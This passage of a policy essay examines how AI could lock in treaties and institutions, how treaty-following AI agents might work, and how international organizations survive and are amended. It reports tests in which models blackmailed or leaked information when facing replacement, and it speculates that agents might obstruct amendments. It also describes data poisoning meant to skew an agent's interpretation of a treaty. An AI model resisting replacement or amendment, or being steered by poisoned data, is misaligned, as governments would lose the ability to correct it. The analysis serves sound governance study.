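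*Ulysses Unbound* takes an example from Spinoza that supports Seip better than it supports self-binding. To show that laws can bind even a king, Spinoza cited the Persian kings of Daniel 6, who could not repeal an established law. In that chapter, courtiers persuade King Darius to sign an irrevocable decree and then use it to have Daniel, his best official, thrown to the lions. The founders of an AI treaty could do something similar to latecomers. Countries that already had powerful models might agree to a permanent cap that barely constrained them and kept everyone else behind.

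Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over the living. His main answer, as Kis reports it, doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. A group can't decide anything until it has settled how to decide, and if its members can reopen the procedure whenever they dislike a result, they will never reach a decision. By making the procedure hard to change, the founders give later generations an ability to decide together that they would otherwise lack.

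Waldron calls settling on a procedure mere "pre-decision" because it doesn't exclude any particular outcome. Kis replies that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, so choosing one does exclude some outcomes, at least in practice. For example, if changing the training limit in an AI treaty requires a unanimous vote, a single member can keep an obsolete limit in place.

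Holmes's argument justifies entrenching the procedure for changing a limit but does little to justify entrenching the limit itself. It is compatible with Jefferson's milder proposal. It leaves open which procedure the founders should choose, and Seip's remark is a reason to check who would gain from their choice.

### How AI could make an institution permanent

Human institutions have always had unofficial ways to change. Leaders die, officials stop enforcing rules that have become silly, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would allow an institution to block these kinds of change. It makes three claims about what would be feasible, without predicting that anyone will do it.

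The first claim is that an institution could preserve detailed goals without losing any information. Suppose several computers store the same binary digit, and each has a 1% chance of corrupting it. With three computers, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five, about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies should be far apart. Later readers may still dispute what a perfectly preserved text means, so the institution would also store a mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders. When a hard case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind and ask it how the text applies.

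The second claim is that AI systems could pursue those goals competently and faithfully. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors think solving a relatively easy version would be enough, since the systems need only human-level ability and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive checks. The systems must also keep the same goals as they learn. To prevent drift, the institution could often reset them to a tested state, have less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones, and put important decisions to many copies that had heard the evidence in different orders. If an argument still threatened to change their goals, the institution could forbid them to consider it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

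The third claim is that such an institution could survive for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Its loyal AI systems could outnumber people and watch anyone who might build a weapon of mass destruction or a rival institution. Natural disasters would do little lasting damage, because copies elsewhere could rebuild whatever was lost. The main remaining threats would be alien civilizations and, eventually, running out of usable resources.

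*AGI and Lock-in* expresses the most doubt about the second claim, because nobody can show that they have excluded every source of drift. Alignment may also fail altogether, but in the paper's view misaligned AI systems would then probably end up in charge, so that would hardly preserve ordinary politics. Institutions that reflect seriously on ethics might also all reach similar conclusions, in which case only those that refused to reflect could lock in something different.

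Politics is a bigger obstacle to the third claim. States that can't agree on how to inspect each other's data centres are unlikely to give a joint institution the power to overrule them all. The paper accepts that coordination would be harder than paying for stability, but suggests that AI might make it easier. Rivals could design AI systems that embodied a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. This would solve the commitment problem because neither side could later bribe or dismiss the enforcer.

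The paper also concedes that perhaps almost no one would want to build an institution they could never change. But nobody would have to make that choice all at once. A government could secure a few decades of stability, and each successor could extend it. The risk also accumulates. If the world had a 1% chance each year of entering an arrangement it could never leave, the chance over a century would be 63%.

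This would matter even if an AI institution lasted far less than a million years. If AI systems ran its inspections, chip controls and finances, it could keep enforcing a rule for thirty years after its members had come to regret it. That requires only weak versions of the first two claims, plus an amendment procedure that the members can't get to work.

### Treaties carried out by AI agents

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a far more modest way to build a commitment into AI systems. A state's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own from general instructions, would obey the state unless an order would breach a designated treaty. This is meant to let rivals verify compliance without exposing the state's secrets. If agents do most of the government's work and refuse any task the treaty forbids, rivals can concentrate on checking the agents.

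Suppose a treaty caps "a training run" at 10^26 FLOP, and a ministry tells its AI agent to schedule two runs of 6 × 10^25 each and combine the resulting models. Before acting, the agent checks for treaty problems and finds the cap. It considers whether the plan counts as two lawful runs or as one unlawful run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in two parts. If the text doesn't settle this, the agent consults related rules and any rulings on the treaty, and ranks the two readings. It then estimates how likely the order is to breach the treaty, compares this with the legal risk the treaty tolerates, and either goes ahead or refuses. The agent itself would have no legal duties. Its designers would build in the treaty as a constraint, much as AI companies train models to follow a written constitution, and the state would remain responsible for what the agent did.

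One option is to let the agent interpret the treaty using the standard rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The purpose of the cap suggests adding the two runs together. But the ministry's lawyers would defend the other reading, and few governments will want an agent less loyal than their lawyers. Agents from different countries could then interpret the same sentence differently.

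Outsiders could also manipulate how an agent interprets a treaty. Under the Vienna rules, interpreters must consider how states have applied a treaty in practice, and a state could flood the internet with false evidence of that practice. The article cites the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that produced up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Legal skill looks like less of a problem. In a 2025 international law competition, AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organization. It is harder to know whether an agent's written reasoning reflects how it reached its decision.

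The other option is a tribunal of human judges, which would rule on incidents as they occurred and on hypothetical cases in advance. The agents would follow its rulings. According to the article, a tribunal could drift away from what the members want and drive some of them out. But it could also change its mind, so the agents would not be stuck with a text written at one moment. A tribunal is probably the members' best protection against an early misreading, because someone other than the agents would have the authority to correct it.

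The article covers amendments in less detail. Agents would have to take later agreements into account, either through retraining or by looking them up. If only some members accepted a change, each state's agents would need to know which version applied to them. Both methods have drawbacks. Suppose the members lower the cap to 5 × 10^25 from 1 January. If agents consult an official database before each decision, they can all switch on the same day. But whoever controls the database then controls which rules the agents follow, and a forged amendment would take effect just as quickly. If developers train the treaty into the models instead, forgery is harder, but each amendment means retraining and re-verifying the models. States that finished early would be following a stricter limit than their rivals.

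Agents might also resist amendments. The article cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement, or when a company's new direction conflicted with the goal they had been given. An amendment is that kind of change in direction. The article also raises the question of whether agents that do AI research should ensure that all future versions comply with the original treaty. If designers took "original" literally, those agents would have a reason to obstruct every amendment.

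A subtler risk is that the agents' own decisions would entrench whichever reading of the treaty they adopted first. Each agent might make hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, and the article suggests that these could count as evidence of state practice and so protect the treaty's meaning from manipulation. But human officials can let an obsolete rule lapse by ignoring it, while agents that always applied it would keep producing evidence that it was still in force. Members could avoid this by agreeing that an agent's decisions don't count as evidence of what the members intended.

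The hardest question is who can remove the constraint. If each government can remove it from its own agents at will, the treaty is little more credible than an ordinary promise. If nobody can, the members are bound by it even when they all want to change it. As a middle course, removal could require digital signatures from as many governments as the treaty requires for an amendment. No government could then free its agents alone, but enough governments acting together could free or redirect all of them.

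### A lock that protects revision

Some protections may still deserve to be permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* gives basic human rights as a possible example and points out that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. It suggests an institution that could change only through a few endorsed means, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

A rule is a good candidate for locking in if a single breach could do irreversible harm, if keeping the rule unnecessarily would do little harm, and if its meaning doesn't depend on the state of technology. A ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons does well on all three tests. A compute threshold fails the last one within a few years. A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to judge. A breach might do irreversible harm, but people disagree about what counts as superintelligence, and if someone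 found a safe way to build it, the ban could deprive every later generation of its benefits.

The power to revise is itself a candidate. A rule to protect it might have four parts:

- No member, official or AI system may do anything that would leave the members unable to amend the treaty.
- AI systems that apply the treaty must apply every valid amendment from its starting date, and must not try to influence the vote.
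- An amendment that makes later amendments harder must pass by the new, higher majority. If members want to require three-quarters of the votes in future, they need three-quarters now.
- These provisions also protect themselves. Otherwise a majority could repeal them first and then lock in whatever it liked.

A rule that only stops members from abolishing revision is also a form of lock-in, and Waldron's point about disagreement applies to it. Later members may believe in good faith that the founders chose a bad procedure, but they could still replace it with a better one. The rule wouldn't stop them from making bad decisions by lawful vote, but their successors could reverse those decisions unless the damage was physical and permanent.

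The members might also stop meeting, because of a war or a long deadlock, while AI systems kept enforcing the last version of the treaty. One safeguard is to require members to confirm periodically, say every five years, that the institution still works. If they didn't, the systems would enforce only the few permanent bans. Madison's objection to expiring laws applies here too, since a hostile state could try to end the other limits by refusing to confirm. Confirmation should therefore require few members, perhaps a third, even if changing the limits requires many more.

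## Which international organizations survive

Studies of hundreds of international organizations have not found that flexible founding treaties make them last longer. Survival is much more clearly associated with a large staff. Many scholars still expect flexible institutions to outlast rigid ones, because members who can change an institution's rules have less reason to abandon it. If they are right, an AI institution that was easy to revise would also last longer. National constitutions do seem to last longer when they are easier to amend.

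### How researchers measure survival

Averaging the ages at which organizations ended understates how long they last, because it leaves out the ones that are still running. Suppose one body ended after 10 years, another ended after 40, and a third is still running after 60. The average age at ending is 25, even though two of the three lasted at least 40 years.

Survival analysis includes organizations that still exist, counting each for the time it has been observed. Suppose 20 of 100 organizations end in their first decade, so 80% survive it. Ten of the remaining 80 are too young to have finished a second decade, so they are left out of the calculation for that decade. If 7 of the other 70 end in that decade, 90% survive it. The chance of lasting twenty years is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

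Statisticians use the word "hazard" for the risk that an organization which has lasted this long will end in the next short period, such as a year. The main studies use a Cox model, which estimates how much each feature of an organization multiplies that risk:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t, each x is a feature such as the number of members, and each β measures how the risk varies with that feature. For a yes-or-no feature, exp(β) is the risk with the feature divided by the risk without it, so a β of −0.69 means half the risk and a β of 0.69 means double. These are correlations, so organizations with a feature may last longer for other reasons.

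### How organizations have ended

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended. They had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within their first two decades.

In many of these cases the work continued elsewhere. A successor with a significantly different membership, mandate or function replaced 61 of the organizations, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body. Members formally dissolved 58, and 48 ended through inactivity. Only four ended because their treaties expired. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) uses a dataset that leaves out most replacements and mergers, and finds a death rate of 26% (140 of 534).

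The 61 successions are a problem for the theory that states prefer to reform an existing body because founding a new one is so difficult. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that states may start again to get around a few members who block reform, though she leaves this for others to test. The League of Nations ended partly for similar political reasons. It had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, and the United States had never joined. Dijkstra and Debre explain that the founders of the United Nations wanted a fresh start and accepted the work of negotiating one. The UN then took over the League's buildings and archives, along with about 200 of its officials.

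Replacing an institution is a way to revise it when its own procedures have failed. But replacement reopens every part of the agreement at once. A government that regretted letting inspectors into its data centres could refuse to accept them in the new AI treaty. The other members would also have to keep the old limits in force until the new ones were ready.

Wars and changes in the balance of power account for many of the endings. Of the organizations that existed at the time, 29% ended in the 1940s, 5% in the 1980s, and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, an organization with ten more members has a 27% lower risk of ending. She warns that this link may partly reflect success, since effective organizations attract members and failing ones lose them.

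Technical and scientific organizations also had about a 40% lower risk of ending than economic ones. When she counted only endings in which no other body formally took over, the risk was 53% lower for technical and scientific organizations and 79% higher for security organizations. An AI standard-setter might last as long as a technical body such as the telegraph union. An inspectorate meant to restrain a race between rival powers is more like a security organization, and its members may stop wanting it when relations between those powers change.

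Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did not measure flexibility or voting rules. Voting procedures, in her view, were too hard to compare between organizations founded many decades apart.

### Do flexible treaties help?

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested flexibility directly. They drew a sample of 150 organizations, balanced by subject and region, and added a few prominent ones, such as NATO, if the draw had missed them. The sample covers 1815 to 2014. For each organization they read the founding treaty and answered four yes-or-no questions:

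- Does it let members withdraw or make reservations?
- Does it contain an amendment procedure or a sunset clause, which ends the treaty on a set date unless members renew it?
- Is the mandate vague enough to leave room for interpretation?
- Can the main decision-making body act by majority vote, without consensus?

An organization with three or four of these features counted as highly flexible.

The study counted 61 of the 150 organizations as failures, of three kinds. Thirty-six died, meaning that they closed, stopped meeting for more than ten years or fell below three members, and no other body continued their work. Another 16 were replaced by a new organization, as the World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Nine became part of an existing organization, as the Schengen agreement on open borders became part of the European Union. The remaining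 89 still existed in 2014.

The table converts the published coefficients for 1945 to 2014 into relative risks of death. A value of 1 means no difference, and the last column gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval).

| Feature | Risk of death relative to organizations without it | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 permanent staff | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.59 |
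| High overall flexibility | 1.13 | 0.37 to 3.4 |
| Withdrawal clause | 1.40 | 0.50 to 3.9 |
| Amendment or sunset clause | 0.79 | 0.23 to 2.7 |
| Vague mandate | 0.36 | 0.12 to 1.09 |

The effect of staff size is large. If 60% of small organizations lasted fifty years, a relative risk of 0.11 would mean that about 95% of otherwise similar large ones lasted that long. Over the whole period since 1815, the effect is weaker but still substantial, with a relative risk of 0.23.

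Overall flexibility made almost no difference to survival in the central estimate, but the plausible range runs from about a third of the risk of death to more than three times the risk. With only 36 deaths in the sample, even a fairly large benefit could have gone undetected. Debre and Dijkstra's conclusion that flexibility in treaties has no effect on survival, apart from majority voting, is therefore too strong.

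The treaties were also too similar for a precise test. Only about a quarter lacked an amendment procedure or rules on withdrawal, and many of the others followed the same template. The yes-or-no coding also doesn't distinguish a treaty that needs unanimity for every amendment from one that a simple majority can change, a difference that is crucial for a compute threshold. So the study is good evidence that having some amendment clause does not guarantee a long life, but it doesn't show which procedure designers should choose.

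Of the three treaty clauses, vague mandates came closest to showing a benefit, though the result narrowly misses statistical significance. A vague mandate lets an organization take on new work without amending its treaty. In an AI treaty, vagueness would also make it harder to tell whether members were keeping their promises. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules for this reason.

The effect of majority voting changed with an organization's age. According to the coefficients, an organization that votes by majority has about six times the risk of death of a consensus-based one at age five. The risks are equal at about 13 years, and by age 30 the majority-voting organization has only a fifth of the risk. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions may need time to settle. States outvoted in the early years may also have little invested in the organization and be quick to give up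 on it. An AI institution could therefore require broad agreement at first and move to majority votes later. But only 12 of the 60 majority-voting organizations in the sample died, so the evidence for this design is thin.

Replacement followed a different pattern from death. Organizations with stronger institutions, such as courts or powers to enforce decisions, had about 81% less risk of replacement, while a large staff made no clear difference. Replacement was also more likely where members' interests diverged, as measured by their votes in the UN General Assembly. This fits the idea that states create a new organization when disagreement has blocked reform of the old one, although there were only 16 cases.

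Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect from wars between members, shrinking economies or shifts in the distribution of power. This need not conflict with the surge of endings in the 1940s, because the two studies measured different things. A world war can destroy an organization by cutting off its funds and travel, even if its members are not fighting each other.

### Does a large staff keep an organization alive?

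Staff can probably save an organization by brokering compromises between members, finding new tasks when the old ones run out and raising money when a major donor leaves. In 2018 the United States announced that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and the agency kept working by lobbying other governments to pay more. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its usefulness. Its staff then helped give it a new role managing global capital flows and lending to wealthy economies.

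The obvious objection is that powerful states give large staffs to the organizations they already mean to keep. A made-up example shows how much this could explain. Suppose staff size has no effect on survival. Powerful states care about 60 of 150 organizations, and 5% of those die, compared with 40% of the other 90. If the states give large staffs to 48 of the 60 and 9 of the 90, about 11% of the organizations with large staffs will die, compared with 35% of those with small staffs.

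These figures happen to be close to the real ones. Dijkstra and Debre found that 10% of "major" organizations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. They counted an organization as major if it had a large membership, strong institutions or at least 50 staff. Among organizations with at least 50 staff, only 5% had died. In their earlier study, they acknowledged the objection but didn't take sides, saying they only wanted to establish a relationship.

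They also could find exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They coded an organization as small if the historical literature described it but gave no sign of a sizable bureaucracy. Some of these organizations may have had larger staffs, in which case the true effect of staff size is smaller than the estimate.

The exceptions suggest that a large staff isn't enough to keep an organization alive. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and closed in 1952. Its mandate was temporary, its refugee camps in Europe were of little use for other work, and the United States, which paid more than half its budget, wanted it to end. An AI inspectorate that relied on one country for most of its money would be similarly vulnerable, however many inspectors it employed.

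The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which promoted cooperation on computing from 1974, is a closer parallel to AI. It had 40 member states and 82 staff, but it closed in 1988. Debre and Dijkstra blame a rapidly changing field and competition from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

More recent work suggests that competition isn't usually fatal. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites earlier findings that overlap between institutions, and even economic crises, can help organizations last. Its own analysis of 532 organizations finds that they generally survive a member's departure too. This is mildly encouraging for the "regime complex" of overlapping AI bodies that the Carnegie Endowment expects.

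A large permanent staff is a good sign for a government deciding whether to rely on an AI institution, because either the staff will help the institution survive or their salaries show that powerful members want it to. But if the objection is correct, hiring more people would do little to help designers preserve a body that the United States and China don't want.

### Alive but doing little

An international organization can survive without achieving its purpose. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organizations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013, and classified each one year by year. An organization was alive if it was active and its members traded at least as much with each other as an economic model predicted from their wealth, distance, languages and colonial ties. It was a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than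 predicted, and dead if it had no visible activity.

Across all the years, about 52% of the observations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. A study that counted only deaths would have treated the zombies as successes.

The measure is rough because members may trade little for reasons no organization could fix, and some organizations do useful work outside their original field. The Economic Community of West African States never did much to free trade, but from 1990 it turned to security and developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Researchers also disagree about whether some organizations are alive. Gray counts the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organization, as alive again in 2013 after a long period as a zombie. Dijkstra and Debre list it as dead because its members have not held a full meeting since 2007.

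Gray argues that an organization's vitality depends on the quality of its staff and their freedom to act. Organizations with more independent secretariats were more likely to be alive. So were those based in more attractive cities, which she used as an indirect measure of how easily an organization can recruit good people. She measured a city's attractiveness by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for working in difficult places.

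Her example is CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organization headquartered in Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was relatively prosperous when the organization began, and CARICOM's early staff were strong. The country later became one of the poorest in the region, crime in the capital rose, and CARICOM had trouble filling senior posts.

This partly answers the objection about powerful states. The founders chose Georgetown for political reasons and could not have foreseen its decline, so they did not pick an unattractive city for a body they expected to fail. But a country's decline can weaken cooperation in other ways, and the data on city conditions begin only in 1997. Still, the case supports Wallsten's advice to put people first. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world, and a pleasant city would not make up for a much lower salary.

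An AI inspectorate that keeps operating but no longer does its job could do more harm than one that has shut down, because governments might go on trusting its certificates long after its threshold had become obsolete.

Gray has since softened her view of inactivity. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026), a policy brief for the United Nations University, distinguishes four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Gray argues that an organization that keeps meeting while stagnant can preserve its legal authority, institutional memory and channels for coordination, and so be ready to adapt when politics allows. An AI body that had stagnated might be very useful in a crisis, since leaders would not have to create one overnight. Until then, its members would have to be honest about which of its limits still worked.

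Her brief also recommends finding out why an organization has stalled before trying to reform it. More staff won't help if governments no longer want the work done, and a new treaty won't help if they still want it done but the secretariat lacks the capacity.

### Why constitutions are different

The best evidence in favour of flexibility comes from national constitutions. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) finds that only half last more than 19 years, the lifespan Jefferson proposed for them. Crises put constitutions at risk, but the book identifies three design features that can lower that risk substantially: flexibility, a high level of detail, and inclusion, which means that much of the population has a say.

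The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* reports that constitutions last longer where courts can review laws and where the threshold for amendment is relatively low. If a constitution is too rigid to keep up with the times, people have to replace it. The US Constitution has lasted since 1789 despite being very hard to amend, though judges have often changed what it means in practice.

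The results for constitutions and international organizations differ partly because the work on constitutions considers how easy amendment is, whereas Debre and Dijkstra recorded only whether a treaty provided for it. Also, when a constitution ends, the country usually continues and adopts another, so the closest equivalent is the replacement of an organization. Debre and Dijkstra found no benefit from flexibility there either, but with only 16 replacements in the data, the risk for flexible organizations could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the risk for others to six times as high.

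Judges can also reinterpret constitutions, and the staff of international organizations can reinterpret their mandates, without any formal amendment. Some of the benefit that Debre and Dijkstra attribute to a large staff may therefore come from the flexibility that officials exercise in this way. Their measure of flexibility covers only formal rules, so it can't show whether this is true.

Detail seems to help constitutions survive, but the evidence on organizations, which is weak, favours vague mandates. This may be because citizens want to know exactly what their constitution guarantees, whereas an organization needs room to find new work if its first task disappears. An AI treaty might need both detailed limits that members can check and a broader mandate for the staff who study new risks.

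The largest difference between constitutions and international organizations may be that unhappy members can neglect an organization without ending it. People who can't amend their constitution must eventually replace it or put up with it, because a country needs some kind of constitution. A state that dislikes an international organization can take the easier course of sending junior officials to meetings, paying its dues late and ignoring the rules. Rigid rules could therefore do a great deal of damage to an AI institution without shortening its life, and studies that count only the organizations that end would miss that damage.

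## Fixed purposes with changeable details: how treaties are amended

The studies of survival recorded whether a treaty had an amendment procedure, but not how it worked. Some procedures can change a number in about a year, while others have taken decades or failed. Treaties on technical subjects often have a hard procedure for amending the main articles, which state the purpose and set up the institution, and an easier one for the annexes and schedules, which hold the numbers, lists and test methods.

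Separating fixed purposes from changeable details is supposed to keep a treaty's purpose credible while allowing its details to be revised. A parliament that ratified an AI treaty could trust that a ban on superintelligence would stay in place, while accepting that the training limit supporting it would change. But the members have to agree on what counts as a detail. A compute threshold is hard to classify because it is a number that also determines who may build what.

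### Amendments that each state must ratify

Under the usual procedure, a conference adopts an amendment and each government then decides whether to ratify it, often after a vote in its parliament. The amendment takes effect once enough governments have ratified it, and it usually binds only those that have.

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a fairly successful example. It extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that had replaced some of the banned chemicals. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Island states proposed controlling them in 2009, the parties agreed in October 2016, and the amendment took effect in January 2019. The United States did not ratify it until 2022, so for almost four years it belonged to the protocol without being subject to the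 new limits.

Shipping treaties have been even harder to amend. Early ones usually needed two-thirds of their members to accept an amendment, according to *Conventions*, an account by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. As more states joined, amending a treaty came to require more acceptances than bringing it into force had. Between 1966 and 1973, members adopted a series of amendments to the 1960 ship-safety convention, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. A 1971 amendment on the tanks of oil tankers is still not in force, according to the maritime law database i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* (1971). A change that gave one of the IMO's own committees a formal place in its constitution took 17 years, from 1991 to 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*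 (1991).

A government that is busy, or has no ships of the relevant kind, holds up the amendment by doing nothing, even if it has no objection.

### A vote that binds everyone

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the amounts and dates for chemicals already on its lists through an "adjustment," which doesn't need ratification. Adding a new chemical, as they did with HFCs, requires an amendment, which is slower because it must be ratified.

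The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The parties must first try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort, with a two-thirds majority required. An adopted adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, according to the provision quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A government that can't accept the adjustment can lawfully refuse it only by leaving the protocol.

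In December 1995, for example, the parties lowered a number in the formula that limits hydrochlorofluorocarbons, another family of refrigerants. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight". The new figure bound all parties from 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Lowering a limit on AI training would be a similar edit.

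Under the original 1987 voting rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which protected the largest users. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that test with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties. An AI treaty could use a similar rule. Suppose it has 100 members, ten of which have frontier developers. Under a plain two-thirds rule, 67 countries without frontier developers could impose a cut on those ten. If the cut also needed a majority of the ten, at least six of them would have to agree, but any five of the ten could block a cut that all the other members wanted.

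### Counting silence as consent

The 1974 version of the ship-safety convention, known as SOLAS, uses tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. The steps appear in i-law's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2004):

- The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
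- The committee adopts the amendment by two-thirds of the member governments present and voting, with at least a third of all members in the room.
- Governments then have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses.
- The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later.

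Suppose a treaty has 150 members, of which 60 support an amendment, 10 oppose it and 80 never reply. If two-thirds must accept, the amendment needs 100 supporters and fails. Under tacit acceptance, the same amendment would pass, because blocking it would take 51 objections and only 10 members oppose it.

The IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The most recent changes, which the committee adopted in May 2026, will apply from 1 January 2028, according to *IMO MSC 111*, a summary by DNV, a company that certifies ships. Amendments to the convention's main articles and to the first chapter of its annex still need express acceptance by two-thirds of governments.

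Under SOLAS, a government that objects to an amendment doesn't have to apply it, and any government can give itself an extra year to apply it. Changes to a ship's structure normally apply only to ships whose construction starts after the amendment takes effect. These concessions make sense for shipbuilding but would be dangerous in an AI race. If one objector kept a training limit ten times higher than its rivals had, they would probably object too. A more useful model for AI is the SOLAS rule that governments that have accepted an amendment need not recognise an objector's safety certificates on the matter the amendment covers. Members of an AI treaty could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to a state that kept the old limit.

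Tacit acceptance also speeds up only what happens after adoption, so it doesn't help when governments block adoption itself. MARPOL, the IMO's pollution convention, uses the same procedure, and in 2025 countries agreed on amendments that would put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked their adoption later that year. At talks in London in December 2026, governments approved a weaker version of the measures, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), but did not adopt it. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries backed the core design, but talks will continue in 2027.

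### Adding nerve agents to a list

*Article XV Amendments* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out two procedures that contrast especially sharply. Amending the main text first requires a third of the members to support holding a conference. A majority of all members must then vote yes, and none may vote no. Once every government that voted yes has ratified the amendment, it binds all members, including those that abstained. A single government can therefore stop an amendment by voting no, or by voting yes and never ratifying.

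Annex changes of "an administrative or technical nature" are much easier to make. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends approval and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes, and it normally binds every member 180 days after the official notice. The whole process takes 12 to 14 months if everyone uses the full time, depending on whether the director-general's 60 days overlap with the Council's 90. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the full conference of members, which can still approve it, so a single member can delay a change but can't veto it.

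The drafters knew that annexes could contain politically contentious provisions, so they excluded several from the easy procedure. These include the rules for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at another member's request. But the drafters let every change to the list of chemicals go through the easy procedure.

Even so, nobody changed the list for 22 years. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the list, and Britain blamed Russia. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed one set of additions, and Russia proposed another. The conference adopted both in November 2019, the first changes in the list's history, as China Daily reported. They took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal, which is quick given Britain's accusation against Russia.

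Novichok weapons were illegal even before they were listed, because the convention bans any toxic chemical that a state makes as a weapon. Listing adds duties to declare the chemical and admit inspectors. A fixed purpose can therefore cover new inventions while the details are being updated. An AI treaty that banned superintelligence "by any means" would still apply to a developer who found a way to build it with very little computation. Inspectors would have a harder time, though, because counting chips wouldn't show them what a developer intends.

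### Framework conventions

A framework convention postpones most of the details. States first agree on objectives, general duties and a body that will keep meeting, and then negotiate separate treaties, called protocols, with specific obligations. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider whether this would work for AI. It would let rival states sign a vague text while they still disagree about the specifics, which could wait until people understand the technology better. Villalobos and Maas warn that a detailed treaty written in haste could remain in force for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend.

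The protocols may take decades too. Villalobos and Maas compare when conventions and their protocols took effect. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the framework convention on climate change, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The two biodiversity protocols took effect 10 and 21 years after their convention. The exception is the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which took effect only four months after its parent convention. Diplomats had concluded those two agreements less than three years apart.

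There is reason to expect AI treaties to resemble the climate treaties more than the ozone ones. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whose work Villalobos and Maas draw on, argues that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. Meanwhile, some governments may treat the framework's vague minimum as all they have to do. States can also ratify some protocols and not others, so neighbours can have different obligations under the same framework.

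Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid convention, with specific, verifiable obligations wherever states already agree and protocols for the rest. The convention would name the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste was such a hybrid, with detailed rules on transport and a later protocol on liability. The main question for a training limit is whether it would go in the convention or in a protocol. If it were left to a protocol, there would be no limit to revise for the first several years.

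### Two drafts of a superintelligence treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has produced two draft treaties that handle revision very differently. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty would create an agency modeled on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. All member countries would sit in a conference, which would elect ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats.

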